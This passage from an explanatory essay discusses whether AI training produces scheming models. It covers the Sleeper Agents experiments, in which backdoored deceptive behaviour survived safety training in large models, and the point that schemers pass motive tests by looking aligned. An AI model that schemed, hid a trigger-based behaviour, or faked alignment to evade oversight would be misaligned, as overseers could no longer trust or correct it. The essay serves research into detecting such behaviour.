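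The prior here is the pretrained model, so the volume of weights under the initialization distribution is no longer the natural thing to count. But the formula only describes the ideal outcome in situations that occur in training, and doesn't determine how the weights will generalize to other situations or whether a finite run gets close to the ideal.

Reinforcement learning also differs from ordinary regression in that the system's actions determine which situations it learns from next, so an early habit can affect the later training data. Hubinger notes that repeated runs of the same reinforcement learning setup sometimes succeed and sometimes fail completely. He also cites an experiment in which copies of the language model BERT, trained further on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. The logistic regression result, where every starting point leads to the same direction,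 is a poor guide to such cases.

The type of training may matter for scheming in particular. Hubinger considers deceptive alignment unlikely in models that only learn to predict text, and is more concerned about later training. Carlsmith's 25% estimate likewise assumes training on varied, long-running tasks in the real world. So even if text predictors don't scheme, that would be weak evidence that the systems Hubinger and Carlsmith worry about won't.

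### Testing which goals training produces

Repeating training and identifying the resulting goals would measure P(S)/P(N) directly, without estimating volumes. Experiments with simple agents show how this can work. In one that Hubinger describes, an agent trained on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of getting the coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. Countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels, so counting goals would have predicted this outcome badly. However, these agents couldn't have schemed, because they didn't understand their own training.

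Hubinger and colleagues tested larger models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training them to behave badly when a particular trigger appeared and then applying standard safety training. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger reports that safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. Training on adversarial examples made the reasoning more deceptive in the models that wrote it out before answering.

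A critic in the same discussion objected that deception researchers train into a model directly may respond differently to safety training than deception a model develops in pursuit of some other goal. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove deceptive behavior once a model has it, but it can't show how often ordinary training would produce that behavior.

Measuring that rate would take many independent runs. If none of 100 runs produced a schemer, the rate in that setup could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a figure as low as 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a schemer. Fewer might be enough to test Carlsmith's estimate, because his 25% expresses uncertainty about how training works, not a prediction that one run in four will produce a schemer. Perhaps nearly every run of a given kind produces a schemer, or almost none does, in which case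 a few runs could show which.

All of this requires a reliable way to recognize a schemer. Schemers try to look aligned on tests of their motives, so a system that passes could be a schemer or a training saint. Carlsmith therefore expects scheming to be especially hard to detect if researchers can observe only a system's behavior and can't use interpretability tools to examine its internal reasoning.
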